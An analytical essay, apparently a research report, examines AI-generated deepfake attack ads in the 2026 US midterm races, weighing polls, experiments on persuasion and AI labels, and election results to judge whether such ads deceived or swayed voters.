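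Even so, the disclaimer's phrase "in whole or in part" does not make clear which parts were AI-made. Few people would think that a Senate candidate had let someone film him laughing at a card about celebrating 9/11. But the family photo shows nothing impossible, and attack ads often use genuine photos of a candidate beside somebody unpopular. A viewer could hear the disclaimer, assume it referred only to the board game and still believe the photo was real. The photo was not real, but the sponsor defended the ad's message, telling CNN that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in documented reporting about him and his associates.

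The ad probably had a modest paid audience. Front Line Action spent a little over $92,000 on advertising against El-Sayed, according to a federal filing cited in *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), a news agency report republished by the South African broadcaster eNCA. The average for ads on the Wesleyan list was about $620,000. News coverage then showed the images to many more people, but identified them as AI fakes.

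In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund ran a series of deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, having beauty treatments. The fund is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. The invented salon scenes were based on Ossoff's reported campaign spending on hair and makeup, which the ads mocked with the line that he had "a lot to cover up". The ads carried no AI disclaimer, and Georgia law did not require one. Ossoff publicly called on the sponsor to take the ad down. Neither Solender nor eNCA gives a figure for how widely the series ran.

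Of the ads against these three candidates, the salon series was one of the most likely to deceive viewers about an event. Politicians do sit for makeup, and the ads carried no on-screen warning that the footage was synthetic. But the mistake would have been fairly minor, since a viewer who believed the scene would have been wrong about one salon visit and, if the reports were accurate, roughly right about the campaign's spending.

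An earlier deepfake of Ossoff was closer to what people had feared. In November 2025 the campaign of Mike Collins, who became Ossoff's Republican opponent, released a video in which an AI-generated Ossoff mocked farmers and defended a government shutdown, according to CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff*. The attack depended on what Ossoff appeared to say, so viewers who took the video for real could change their opinion of him because of something that never happened.

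### Lifelike pictures of unlikely events

Some AI-generated ads showed scenes that no one would mistake for real events. In New York, the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, showed the Tooth Fairy unable to find cash for children because of the cost of living under Governor Kathy Hochul. Spencer Pratt's cartoonish videos in Los Angeles were similar. Ads like these can still give viewers a false idea about the economy or an opponent, but viewers don't need a disclaimer to know that the scenes are invented.

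Some ads used lifelike fakes and openly said so. Another Blakeman ad opened with on-screen text saying the campaign had asked AI for "a truthful Kathy Hochul ad", then showed Hochul at an expensive dinner and outside a police station, where a man offered her crack. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Governor Josh Shapiro said, "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers." Because the disclaimer was part of the joke, viewers could hardly miss it.

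Satire was not always easy to tell from deception, even for the people who had to make that judgment. Axios reported that Democrats in New York had asked election officials to investigate an ad from a Republican campaign for governor because it lacked the label that state law requires on "materially deceptive" material. The Republican replied that the ad was satire.

An image can look realistic while showing an unlikely event, as most of the well-known ads of 2026 did. The tools could make convincing forgeries, but sponsors mostly used them for ridicule. One possible reason is that a forgery loses much of its value once somebody exposes it, while a joke doesn't depend on anyone believing it. Sponsors also had to expect opponents to examine every frame.

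There were exceptions besides Ossoff's salon and El-Sayed's photo. In Kentucky's 6th congressional district, No Going Back PAC, a group backed by President Trump's own super PAC, ran several deepfakes of the Democrat Zach Dembo. In one scene, Dembo just stared into the camera. Dembo told Solender that he had expected lies about his record but "did not expect them to lie about my appearance". A scene like this gives viewers very little to doubt. It also makes no claim that a fact-checker could easily correct, because any damage comes from making the candidate look worse.

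The known cases may understate how often AI-made scenes fool viewers, because reporters are more likely to write about a defaced Bible than about a dull scene that nobody questions. But dull fakes are often harmless. Almost everyone who sees an AI-made handshake probably takes it for real, and it matters about as little as the stock footage it replaces.

### The voters who said AI ads had fooled them

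The most direct evidence on deception during the campaign is a poll by Scripps News, an American television news service, and the survey company Talker Research. *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reported the result on 14 October. An earlier version of the story, *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026), gave a lower figure. Scripps last edited that version at 8:09 a.m. Eastern time and the later one at 9:22, so 43 per cent is the figure to use. The difference hardly matters, since a poll of 1,000 people would normally have a margin of error of about three points.

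A bigger problem is that neither the headline nor the summary gives the sample or the exact question, so it is unclear what the 43 per cent figure measures. The summary refers to Americans who say AI ads have "confused or even fooled" them, which could include people who were unsure whether a clip was real as well as people who believed a fake. If respondents could answer yes for either experience, the share who had believed a fake would be lower than 43 per cent.

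Even perfect wording would not solve the main difficulty, which is that people can report a deception only after they discover it. A voter who believed in El-Sayed's family photo and never learned that it was fake would truthfully answer no. Other people answer yes by mistake, for example because they wrongly decided that a genuine ad was AI-made and that they had fallen for it. The share of people who say yes is therefore:

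(share who fell for a fake × chance that they found out) + (share who did not × chance that they say yes anyway)

The poll's result of 43 per cent is consistent with very different shares of voters having fallen for a fake. Suppose half of those who fell for one found out and said yes. If 20 per cent of the voters who had not fallen for one also said yes, the true share would be about 77 per cent. If 40 per cent of them said yes, it would be only 30 per cent.

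Mistaken answers could be common, because AI-generated ads were a small minority. They accounted for about 1.6 per cent of political ad spending. Imagine that they were also 1.6 per cent of the ads a voter saw, and that this voter could correctly tell AI-made ads from ordinary ones nine times out of ten. Of every 1,000 ads, the voter would correctly suspect about 14 and wrongly suspect about 98. Only one suspicion in eight would be right, even for someone with a very good eye. (Clips on social media could raise the true share of AI material considerably, which would make more of the suspicions correct.)

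Correct yes answers in the poll are also partly reassuring, because those voters found out before election day that the scenes were AI-made. The poll is therefore better evidence that many people felt unsure about what they were watching than that they voted believing in events that never happened.

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) also found uncertainty. It surveyed 1,036 adults from a randomly recruited panel in late July and early August. Only 20 per cent said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate, and 35 per cent thought AI would make it harder to correct false information. These answers cover everything people associate with AI, including chatbots, not just political ads. They also measure confidence rather than skill, so people who find verification difficult may be harder to deceive than those who find it easy.

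### What experiments can add

Experiments can test whether people mistake deepfakes for real videos without relying on them to notice their own mistakes. Participants in a Utah Valley University study rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos, according to *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, a report by the Utah broadcaster KSL. If this result holds more widely, viewers cannot judge whether a video is real by how it looks and would have to rely mostly on disclaimers, context and corrections.

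Viewers can find a speaker credible without thinking about how the video was made, and might reject the same clip if asked directly whether it was genuine, so a credibility score doesn't show whether they took it for real. A direct test needs a mixture of real and fake videos. If the mixture is even, someone who believes every video or none of them will score 50 per cent without any skill. Researchers therefore have to report errors on real and fake videos separately to show whether people are gullible or suspicious. The harms differ, since too much suspicion leads people to doubt genuine footage.

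Results from a study like this are also hard to apply to a campaign. At home, viewers usually know they are watching an attack ad from one side, and the scene may be far-fetched, such as a Senate candidate drawing in a Bible with crayons. Both should make them less likely to believe it than a plain clip of somebody talking. But they may be half watching while they cook dinner, whereas a participant who has to rate a video is at least paying attention to it. The study is good evidence that a well-made fake can seem as trustworthy as a real recording, but we can't infer from it what share of Georgians thought they had seen Ossoff in a salon.

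### Confusion and false belief

Zelly Martin's warning that voters would have "a harder and harder time telling truth from fiction" was partly borne out. In October, more than two in five voters told pollsters that AI ads had fooled them. Some were surely mistaken about particular ads, but that is also a form of confusion. The poll alone can't show that the problem had grown worse by 2026, which would require asking the same question in an earlier election.

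The warning that voters would believe invented events belongs under "cannot be told". Solender wrote in October that the warnings about deepfakes "are coming true", and this was correct about what campaigns were making. Several sponsors showed real candidates saying or doing things they never said or did, sometimes without a disclaimer. But the only evidence on whether viewers believed these scenes is one poll, which relies on people knowing they had been wrong.

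Pollsters could easily have run a more useful survey. They could have shown Michigan voters a still of the supposed family photo and asked whether El-Sayed had posed for it, then compared people who had seen the ad with similar people who had not. No survey of this kind seems to have been published for the El-Sayed, Ossoff or Talarico ads. Ossoff won by about 18 points and Talarico by about 12 in the ABC News count, but those results don't show whether viewers took the scenes for real, since a candidate can win comfortably while many viewers believe something false about them.

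There are still reasons to doubt that many viewers took the scenes for real. The best-known scenes were far-fetched, some had disclaimers, and reporters and candidates publicly challenged many of them. These reasons are weakest for ads like the Ossoff series, which had a believable scene and no disclaimer, so a survey would have been most useful for those ads.

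## How an AI-made ad could change a vote, and what experiments show

Even an exact count of the people fooled by the ads would not show how many votes the ads changed. Someone in Georgia could have believed that Jon Ossoff had those beauty treatments and voted for him anyway. A Texan who knew that James Talarico never sang in a dress could still have liked him a little less after seeing the ad.

To change a vote, an ad first has to reach a voter who pays attention. It then has to leave an impression, such as a false belief about an event, a belief about the candidate's policies, or just a bad feeling. That impression has to change the voter's opinion of the candidate, and the change has to last until the voter votes. It also has to outweigh party loyalty and everything else the voter cares about, which it rarely will for a committed partisan.

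Fakes that people post for free often reach few viewers. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that social media posts with deepfakes drew fewer views than other posts, whatever their political leaning. Political deepfakes also drew fewer views than non-political ones. Sponsors of paid ads avoid this problem by buying an audience, but viewers can still ignore the ad.

### How little ordinary ads do

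Political scientists were measuring the effects of campaigning long before generative AI, and their results give reason to expect small effects. In a typical field experiment, a campaign contacts a random selection of voters and leaves the rest alone, and researchers later compare the two groups. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in a general election. They added nine new experiments by the political organisation Working America, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

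*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* describes two exceptions. Contact persuaded people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested unusually heavily in finding persuadable voters. It also persuaded them when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded. In one state, Working America used early experiments to learn who was responding. This gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have gained by choosing voters based on polls, past experience and intuition, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*.

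*The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 ads, with 34,000 participants. In 29 separate weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, the researchers randomly assigned a sample of Americans to watch current campaign ads or, for comparison, a car insurance ad. The participants then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. On average, an ad moved the rating of the candidate it was about by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the direction its sponsor wanted. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average could well be zero.

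Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups worked about as well as ads from candidates. But some ads may have been much more effective than others. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the true effects on vote choice varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If that estimate is right, most ads had an effect somewhere between 3 points against the side they were meant to help and nearly 5 points in its favor. An effect of 5 points would matter in a close race. However, the data were also compatible with every ad having the same effect.

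The result for a single ad can be badly misleading. The most successful ad appeared to improve a candidate's rating by 0.43 points, nearly nine times the average effect. (That figure comes from the paper's *Errata*, which corrects eight numbers and leaves the conclusions unchanged.) A researcher who had tested only that ad might have concluded that political advertising is very powerful. Many experiments on AI-made material test only a few items once, so their results call for the same caution.

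The 2016 experiments probably overstate the effect of one ad seen at home, because participants had to watch it and answered questions straight afterwards. In a House district with 300,000 voters, an effect of 0.7 points would be worth about 1,000 votes if half of them watched an average ad and voted immediately afterwards. But the experiments measured the effect of one additional ad about candidates most people already knew well, and a whole campaign's ads could have a larger effect. A literature review from the Social Science Research Council also suggests that ads have the most impact in smaller races, where there is less advertising and voters know less about the candidates.

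Online ads have produced similar results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised trial of digital ads with more than 1.1 million impressions and measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct, the smallest area for which officials report votes. They found a small effect, estimated with reasonable precision. For comparison, the Citizens for Sanity ads about Talarico had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June.

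No one has measured the overall effect of a national advertising campaign, because no candidate will stop advertising to find out. In The New Republic's *Do political ads even work*, the political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw concede that there are "significant limitations" to what is known about how television ads affect election outcomes. The research suggests that any single ad is unlikely to have a large effect, but it does not show that advertising is useless.

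### What AI could add

AI makes ads cheaper to produce. The lower cost doesn't make any one ad more persuasive, but it lets a campaign test many versions and keep the one that works best. Campaigns already run such tests. Hewitt et al. (2024) obtained an archive of randomised ad tests from the company Swayable, whose clients included candidates in 20 of the 36 closest House races of 2022 and in all 11 of the closest Senate races of 2020 and 2022.

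Suppose a campaign makes ten versions of an ad, and their true effects vary as much as those of the 2016 ads seemed to, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version would beat the average one by roughly 3 points, a big improvement on 0.7. But the campaign would first have to identify the best version, and a test with a few hundred viewers for each has a margin of error larger than the differences it is meant to detect. Ten AI versions of the same attack are also likely to be much more alike than 49 ads on different subjects.

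AI can also tailor an ad to each viewer. *Don't Panic Yet* gives the limited effectiveness of AI-driven microtargeting (aiming different messages at narrow groups) as one reason to doubt that AI sways elections. The 2016 experiments support this, because Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to ads by similar amounts. Working America succeeded by choosing whom to talk to. An AI tool that rewrites the message for each person doesn't help with that choice, although a tool that found persuadable voters might.

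The newest thing AI can add to an attack ad is a realistic scene that never happened. A narrator in an ordinary ad can accuse a candidate of holding an extreme view, but a deepfake can show the candidate stating it and appearing to enjoy it. This might affect viewers more strongly because it looks like evidence. But it might make little difference if people accept or reject attacks mostly according to their own party.

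### Experiments with AI-made messages

Few experiments test deepfake attack ads, and the best evidence is old. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. In the first, participants saw an imitation Facebook feed with real news stories about Democratic presidential candidates. Researchers added either an ordinary attack ad or an invented scandal, which appeared as a deepfake video, an audio clip, text or a skit by an impersonator. The deepfake deceived people no more than the other formats. Participants were more likely to doubt a scandal when it reflected badly on their own party, regardless of the evidence for it.

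Deepfakes can do some damage even if they fool people no better than text does. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) cites an earlier experiment by Dobber and colleagues, in which a deepfake lowered people's opinion of the politician it showed in a bad light, and argues that targeting the right audience could amplify the effect. Both experiments used fakes made with tools from 2020 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what a deepfake from 2026 can do.

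A newer Utah Valley University experiment, which KSL reported in June 2026, used more recent tools but did not include an attack. The 632 participants said how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure, watched one of four videos arguing for or against it, two real and two synthetic, and then answered again. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how much the real and synthetic videos changed opinions. Almost 60 per cent of those who saw a deepfake called it real, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw a genuine video.

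This suggests that a synthetic speaker can replace a human one, which could save a campaign money, but it doesn't show that the two are equally persuasive. With roughly 316 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a gap of 5 percentage points, about seven times the average effect of an ad in 2016. A fictional ballot measure is also close to the easiest case for persuasion, because nobody starts with a firm opinion or a party to defend.

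AI has also done well in tests of commercial ads. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) showed people a human-made and an AI-generated ad side by side and asked which they preferred. The AI-generated ads did about as well as the human ones when personalised, and better when they used general persuasion techniques such as scarcity. But getting someone to prefer an ad is much easier than getting them to change their vote.

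AI has done better in conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. But a chatbot can answer a person's objections, which an attack ad can't do, so the conversation studies are poor evidence about the ads against Talarico, Ossoff and El-Sayed. None of these newer experiments tested a deepfake attack on a real candidate, the kind of ad that people worried about most in 2026.

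### When viewers learn that an ad is AI-made

An AI-generated ad could also lose votes for its sponsor. Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested this in 2024 with ads for fictional county commission candidates. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports about 1,000 participants. They saw an ad with the AI label that Michigan requires, with Florida's label, or with no label, then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness.

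The labels hurt the candidates who used AI, Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). The effects were small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label. Participants gave lower ratings to candidates from their own party and candidates with no stated party, but not necessarily to those from the other party. Brennen said participants already rated the other party's candidates so low that their ratings had little room to fall.

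To the researchers' surprise, a label on an attack ad lowered ratings of the attacker but did not improve ratings of the candidate under attack. The label could still help that candidate, because voters compare the two. But it may hurt the sponsor without undoing any damage the ad has done.

The label's wording also affected how people thought the video was made. Michigan's label described the video as "manipulated by technical means" without mentioning AI, and people who saw it mostly guessed that the makers had used video editing. Florida's wording was "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". The ad against El-Sayed in Michigan's Senate race carried wording much closer to Florida's, so its viewers would at least have known that AI was involved.

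The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants later found a stronger reaction. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the foundation's researchers used the same script to make two ads for an invented mayoral candidate, one conventional and one that used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each ad with or without a disclaimer and recorded their reactions moment by moment. As soon as the disclaimer appeared, viewers paid closer attention and approval fell sharply, even for the ad made without AI. Many viewers missed the disclaimer in small type, while larger type reduced trust.

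The association represents people who make political ads, so it has an interest in showing that disclosure rules are harmful. Still, its result is in the same direction as NYU's. The study measured approval of the message while people watched, and a dip during a 30-second ad may not last until the next day. FiftyPlusOne suggested a longer-lasting effect, in which viewers who doubt an accusation because of a labelled fake may also doubt a more credible ad that repeats it.

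Labels have had weaker effects in experiments on written material. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels on messages about public policies. Messages with an AI label and messages with no label differed in persuasion by 0.11 points (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Nearly a third of the people who saw no label assumed that AI had written the message. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed a news article about a proposed policy to a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. An AI label made the article seem less accurate, but the label's wider effects were limited.

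These results don't contradict NYU's. Learning who wrote an argument about tax policy doesn't make the argument better or worse, so a reader can accept both the label and the argument. But the force of a video of a candidate mocking farmers depends on the event having happened. It is reasonable to guess that a label weakens a deepfake more than a written argument, but these experiments did not test that.

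In practice, most voters never saw a label that could have caused a backlash, because most AI-generated ads had no disclaimer and some disclaimers were tiny. The video of Talarico reading his old posts was labelled "AI-generated" in an easy-to-miss font in the lower right-hand corner, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Disclosure was even rarer in candidates' other campaign materials. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) detected AI in 7.6 per cent of text samples and 6.1 per cent of image samples, almost none of which disclosed it. State election laws on AI made little or no difference to how much AI the researchers detected.

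### Talarico's reply

If a sponsor doesn't label its ad as AI-made, the opponent can. In one of Talarico's replies, as Shuham describes it, he walks through a warehouse past television sets playing the Republican attack ads. He rejects the claim about surgery for minors, denies being a member of the Chinese Communist Party, and accuses Ken Paxton and his allies of lying with AI. He says he doesn't need AI himself because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another Talarico ad, which carries the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI", accuses Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centres.

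Polls gave him reason to expect a backlash. Nearly all the likely voters in the consultants' October survey objected to fake videos of an opponent, even with a disclosure, and 73 per cent objected to any use of AI to make ad images or video, according to eNCA. But people can disapprove of a tactic and still vote for the candidate who uses it, particularly if the alternative is the other party.

NYU's 2024 results suggest that any penalty for Paxton would have come mainly from Republicans and independents, since most Democrats already disliked him. But Republicans may have been harder to offend than Democrats. In a *New York Times* and Siena poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, 27 per cent of Republicans called AI "mostly bad", compared with 42 per cent of Democrats.

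Replying to an AI attack ad also gives it more attention, while ignoring it risks letting voters believe it, as *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026) described. Talarico's warehouse ad repeats the accusations to viewers who may not have heard all of them. The ad probably still made sense in a race with so much advertising, because most voters would have come across the attacks anyway. A candidate for a state legislature facing one obscure video might do better to ignore it.

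There seems to be no public test of whether these replies won any votes. The effect of the data-centre ad would be especially hard to judge, because it combines an objection to AI fakes with worries about the AI industry. Shuham quotes Karthik Ganapathy, co-founder of a Democratic group that wants limits on AI, saying that many Americans feel they are "on the losing side" of the technology. A voter who liked the ad may have been responding only to its points about data centres.

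### Mobilisation, and feelings that outlast belief

In October 2026, NYU's Center on Technology Policy published a report on "slopaganda", researchers' term for low-quality AI-made political content. According to the report, as covered by eNCA, such content is "likely more effective at mobilising voters or raising money" than at changing which candidate people choose, and its novelty will probably wear off as people see more of it. Brennen had said much the same about political ads in general, most recently to Michigan Public (2026) in July.

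The forecast fits both the research on ordinary ads and the content of the AI-made ones. A video of Talarico drawing in a Bible with crayons is funny mainly to people who already dislike him, who are also the ones likely to share it or donate. FiftyPlusOne similarly argued that Spencer Pratt's videos in Los Angeles seemed to appeal more to online supporters across the country than to people who could vote for him.

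Direct evidence is thin, though. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour, but from conversations with AI, not ads. None of the ad experiments above measured donations or turnout. NYU's own 2024 study also complicates the forecast, because a candidate's own supporters were among those who rated candidates lower when they noticed an AI label. Mobilising ads are aimed at those supporters, so an ad labelled as AI-made might put off some of the people it was supposed to excite.

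Mobilising supporters can still affect who wins. Converting an opponent's supporter changes the margin by two votes, while turning out a supporter who would have stayed at home changes it by one. If AI-generated ads turned out three supporters for every opponent they converted, mobilisation would change the margin more than persuasion.

Cailin O'Connor warns that a fake can leave a bad feeling even in someone who recognises it as fake, which challenges the idea that such ads rarely persuade. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* makes the same point about positive feelings, using images that linked Donald Trump with P'Nut, an Instagram-famous squirrel that animal control officers put down. The images could make people feel a little warmer towards Trump even if they didn't believe the squirrel had endorsed him.

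NYU's 2024 experiment does not settle whether O'Connor is right. Labelling an attack ad as AI-made did not improve ratings of its target, which would support O'Connor if the ad had harmed the target. But viewers shown the ad without a label rated the attacker and the target about equally, so the ad may have done the target no particular harm. Many viewers also missed the label, and O'Connor's claim is about people who know they are watching a fake. By the rules set out earlier, the warning belongs under "cannot be told".

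It is plausible that a deepfake could leave a bad feeling even in viewers who recognise it as fake, but ordinary attack ads also try to leave a bad feeling. The 2016 experiments would have measured that feeling along with the ads' other effects, yet the average change was only a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. Recognised deepfakes would be a new danger only if they left much more dislike than an ordinary attack ad making the same accusation.

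## The finding that voters were not swayed

CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) concluded on 12 November, nine days after the vote, that AI had not changed the outcome. NPR reported the same conclusion. Experts told CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and weaker trust.

CNA's headline covers only AI ads and foreign meddling, so it leaves open what chatbots did. "Did not seem to" describes only what people had noticed by then. Swaying an election also usually means changing who wins, which is much harder than changing some votes. James Talarico won the Texas race by roughly a million votes, so an attack ad could have turned 20,000 Texans against him without affecting the result. It is therefore easier to show that AI ads did not decide that race than that they changed nobody's vote in it.

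### What the conclusion could rest on

Five kinds of evidence could support the conclusion that voters were not swayed: expert judgement, polls of voters, experiments on the ads, comparisons between places with many and few AI-generated ads, and the election results.

CNA relied at least partly on expert judgement. That judgement has some value, because people who know the research on campaigning have good reason to expect small effects even before looking at 2026. But nine days after the election, experts had no measurement of the 2026 effect to draw on. If several experts agree because they have read the same studies of ordinary ads, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those studies.

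After the 2024 election, researchers at CSMaP, the New York University centre that had searched the platforms' ad libraries, thought the predictions of catastrophe had been premature, but found it "similarly impetuous" to call 2024 the AI election that wasn't. They said there was too little data to draw concrete conclusions. Even a Purdue University team that also collected posts by ordinary users had found just under 500 examples of AI-made political content, going back to 2017. The Wesleyan Media Project's list improves the 2026 record, at least for paid ads, but it shows only that the ads ran.

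The best-known figure from polls taken after the vote measures how many people voted on AI as a political issue, not how many were swayed by AI-generated content. Brent Buchanan, who founded the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* webinar on 10 November that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). A Texan who turned against Talarico after seeing the fake surgery ad would probably tell a pollster that the reason was transgender policy or Talarico's character, not AI.

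The 1 per cent figure does not fully measure AI's importance as an issue. Mills also reported that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that the same opposition had helped shape key races. These findings are compatible with Buchanan's, since voters decide a single question in a ballot measure but weigh dozens in a Senate race.

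Asking voters whether an AI ad changed their minds is unreliable because people are poor judges of what influenced them and may not remember the ad. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign would be better, but those who saw the most ads would still differ from the rest in other ways, such as watching more television.

Randomised experiments solve that problem because chance decides who sees the ad. None of the public experiments discussed earlier tested a deepfake attack on a real 2026 candidate, but campaigns may well have private results. In 2022, candidates in more than half of the closest House races were clients of a single ad-testing company, so it would be surprising if nobody tested an AI-generated ad in 2026. A consultant whose AI ad tested very well would have a commercial reason to publicise it. The lack of such claims is weak evidence that the results were unimpressive,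 but a campaign may also prefer not to share a good method with the other party.

No study comparing different places seems to have appeared between 3 November and early December 2026. That leaves the election results, the only one of the five already available to everyone when CNA published its article.

### The argument from the results

Spending on AI-generated ads in each race is hard to establish, but the best-known AI attacks were in three Senate races, and the targeted candidate won each of them.

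| Senate race | Target of the AI ads | Target's winning margin | Margin of other Democrats in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | James Talarico | about 12 points | 6.4 (attorney general), 6.1 (lieutenant governor) |
| Georgia | Jon Ossoff | 18.1 points | 8.7 (governor) |
| Michigan | Abdul El-Sayed | 7.1 points | 10.9 (governor) |

The Texas margin comes from the ABC News count on the morning after the vote. *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) gave Talarico 60 per cent of the vote, but that was an early figure from election night.

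Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the AI-generated ads in the final count that Deck reported, but the Republicans' loss does not by itself show that the technology did not work. Axios' *Why misinformation didn't wreck the midterms* (2022) used similar evidence after the previous midterms, noting that false claims about voting had not swamped the election as many experts had feared, and that many candidates who denied the result of the 2020 election had lost. But the article also credited platforms, governments and the media with countermeasures that had partly worked, and those candidates could have lost for reasons unrelated to misinformation.

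The argument should compare the result with the same election without the AI ads, but it compares it with a Republican victory. Without the ads, Talarico might have won by 13 points instead of 12. Nobody can rerun the race to find out, which is the basic problem with measuring the effect of anything on a single election.

Many other things helped Democrats in 2026. As Donald Trump became less popular, they gained nine Senate seats, eight of them in states he had won in 2024. In Michigan, the Republican Mike Rogers lost the Senate race by 0.3 points in 2024 and by 7.1 in 2026. With swings of that size, the final result would not show whether an ad had moved the margin by a point.

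In Texas, Radcliffe credited Talarico with appealing to moderate and college-educated Republicans who were uneasy about Ken Paxton's scandals, and with making religious faith a strength for a Democrat. Cobler (2026), in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*, pointed to a bitter primary battle and the most expensive Senate campaigns in the country. Paxton had beaten the sitting Republican senator, John Cornyn, in a May runoff, and some of Cornyn's supporters may never have backed Paxton.

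Comparing candidates within a state removes much of the national swing, because the same people voted in both races on the same day. But this comparison gives conflicting results on whether the AI attacks worked. Talarico and Ossoff each won by about twice the margin of other Democrats in their states, which would suggest that the attacks did nothing or even backfired. In El-Sayed's case, the fake family photo and the "Death to America" cards would seem to have worked, since his margin was almost four points smaller than that of Jocelyn Benson, the Democrat who won the governor's race.

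The Michigan figures show why this logic fails. A gap of 3.7 points is about 180,000 votes, which would mean some 90,000 people had switched sides. Front Line Action spent a little over $92,000 on advertising against El-Sayed, or about a dollar for each person who would have switched. That is wildly implausible for an ad, even with free news coverage. Differences between the candidates are a better explanation. Benson had already won statewide office as secretary of state, while El-Sayed was a former county health director. In Georgia, Ossoff was a sitting senator and the governor's seat was open.

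A campaign that is far behind also has more reason to risk a provocative ad, so AI ads could be common in losing campaigns even if the ads win votes. And because nine in ten of the ads came from the Republican side, a comparison of candidates who used AI with those who did not is mostly between Republicans and Democrats. In a bad year for Republicans, candidates who used AI would look unsuccessful whatever their ads did.

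Comparing Republicans with each other would be fairer, and some AI ads did attack Republicans. Xinhua described one that showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, with the slogan "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Another showed James Fishback, who ran in the Republican primary for governor of Florida, hosting a party with Iranian leaders. Primary voters can't choose between candidates by party, and Kalla and Broockman's finding of zero average effect applies to general elections. If AI attacks changed many votes anywhere in 2026, the primaries are a likely place, and the November results don't cover them.

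The results establish that AI attack ads did not defeat Talarico, Ossoff or El-Sayed, but not whether the ads swayed any voters. If Paxton had won by a point, plenty of people would have credited the crayon ad, with as little evidence as there is now for concluding that voters were not swayed.

### How small an effect can be and still matter

Imagine an AI attack ad that reaches 60 per cent of voters. Among those who see it, the target's share of the two-party vote falls by 0.5 points. This is a little less than the 0.7 points that Coppock and colleagues estimated for an average ad in 2016. The effect on the whole electorate would be:

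Target's vote share: 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.3 points lower

Margin between the candidates: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points

The margin moves by twice as much because each vote the target loses goes to the opponent.

In Michigan, where El-Sayed and Rogers together received 4.7 million votes, about 14,000 people would have changed sides, moving the margin by about 28,000 votes. El-Sayed won by 341,000, so an effect of this size would not have changed the result. A shift of 0.6 points in the margin would have been enough for Rogers to win the 2024 race, which he lost by 19,000 votes. In New Hampshire's 2016 Senate race, Maggie Hassan beat Kelly Ayotte by 1,017 votes, or 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the effect in the example.

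At least one Senate race in 2026 may have been that close. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, won Alaska with 50.14 per cent of the vote, so her lead could have been as small as 0.28 points. Josh Turek, also a Democrat, won Iowa with 50.51 per cent, a lead of at least 1.02 points. The invented ad could have decided the Alaska race but not the one in Iowa.

Republicans lost Alaska, and their AI ads could in principle have caused the loss through the kind of backlash against labelled attack ads seen in New York University's 2024 experiment. If labelled ads had driven even 0.15 per cent of Alaska's voters to Peltola, this could have accounted for her whole lead. There is no evidence that this happened, but because it is possible, the Republican loss does not show that AI had no effect.

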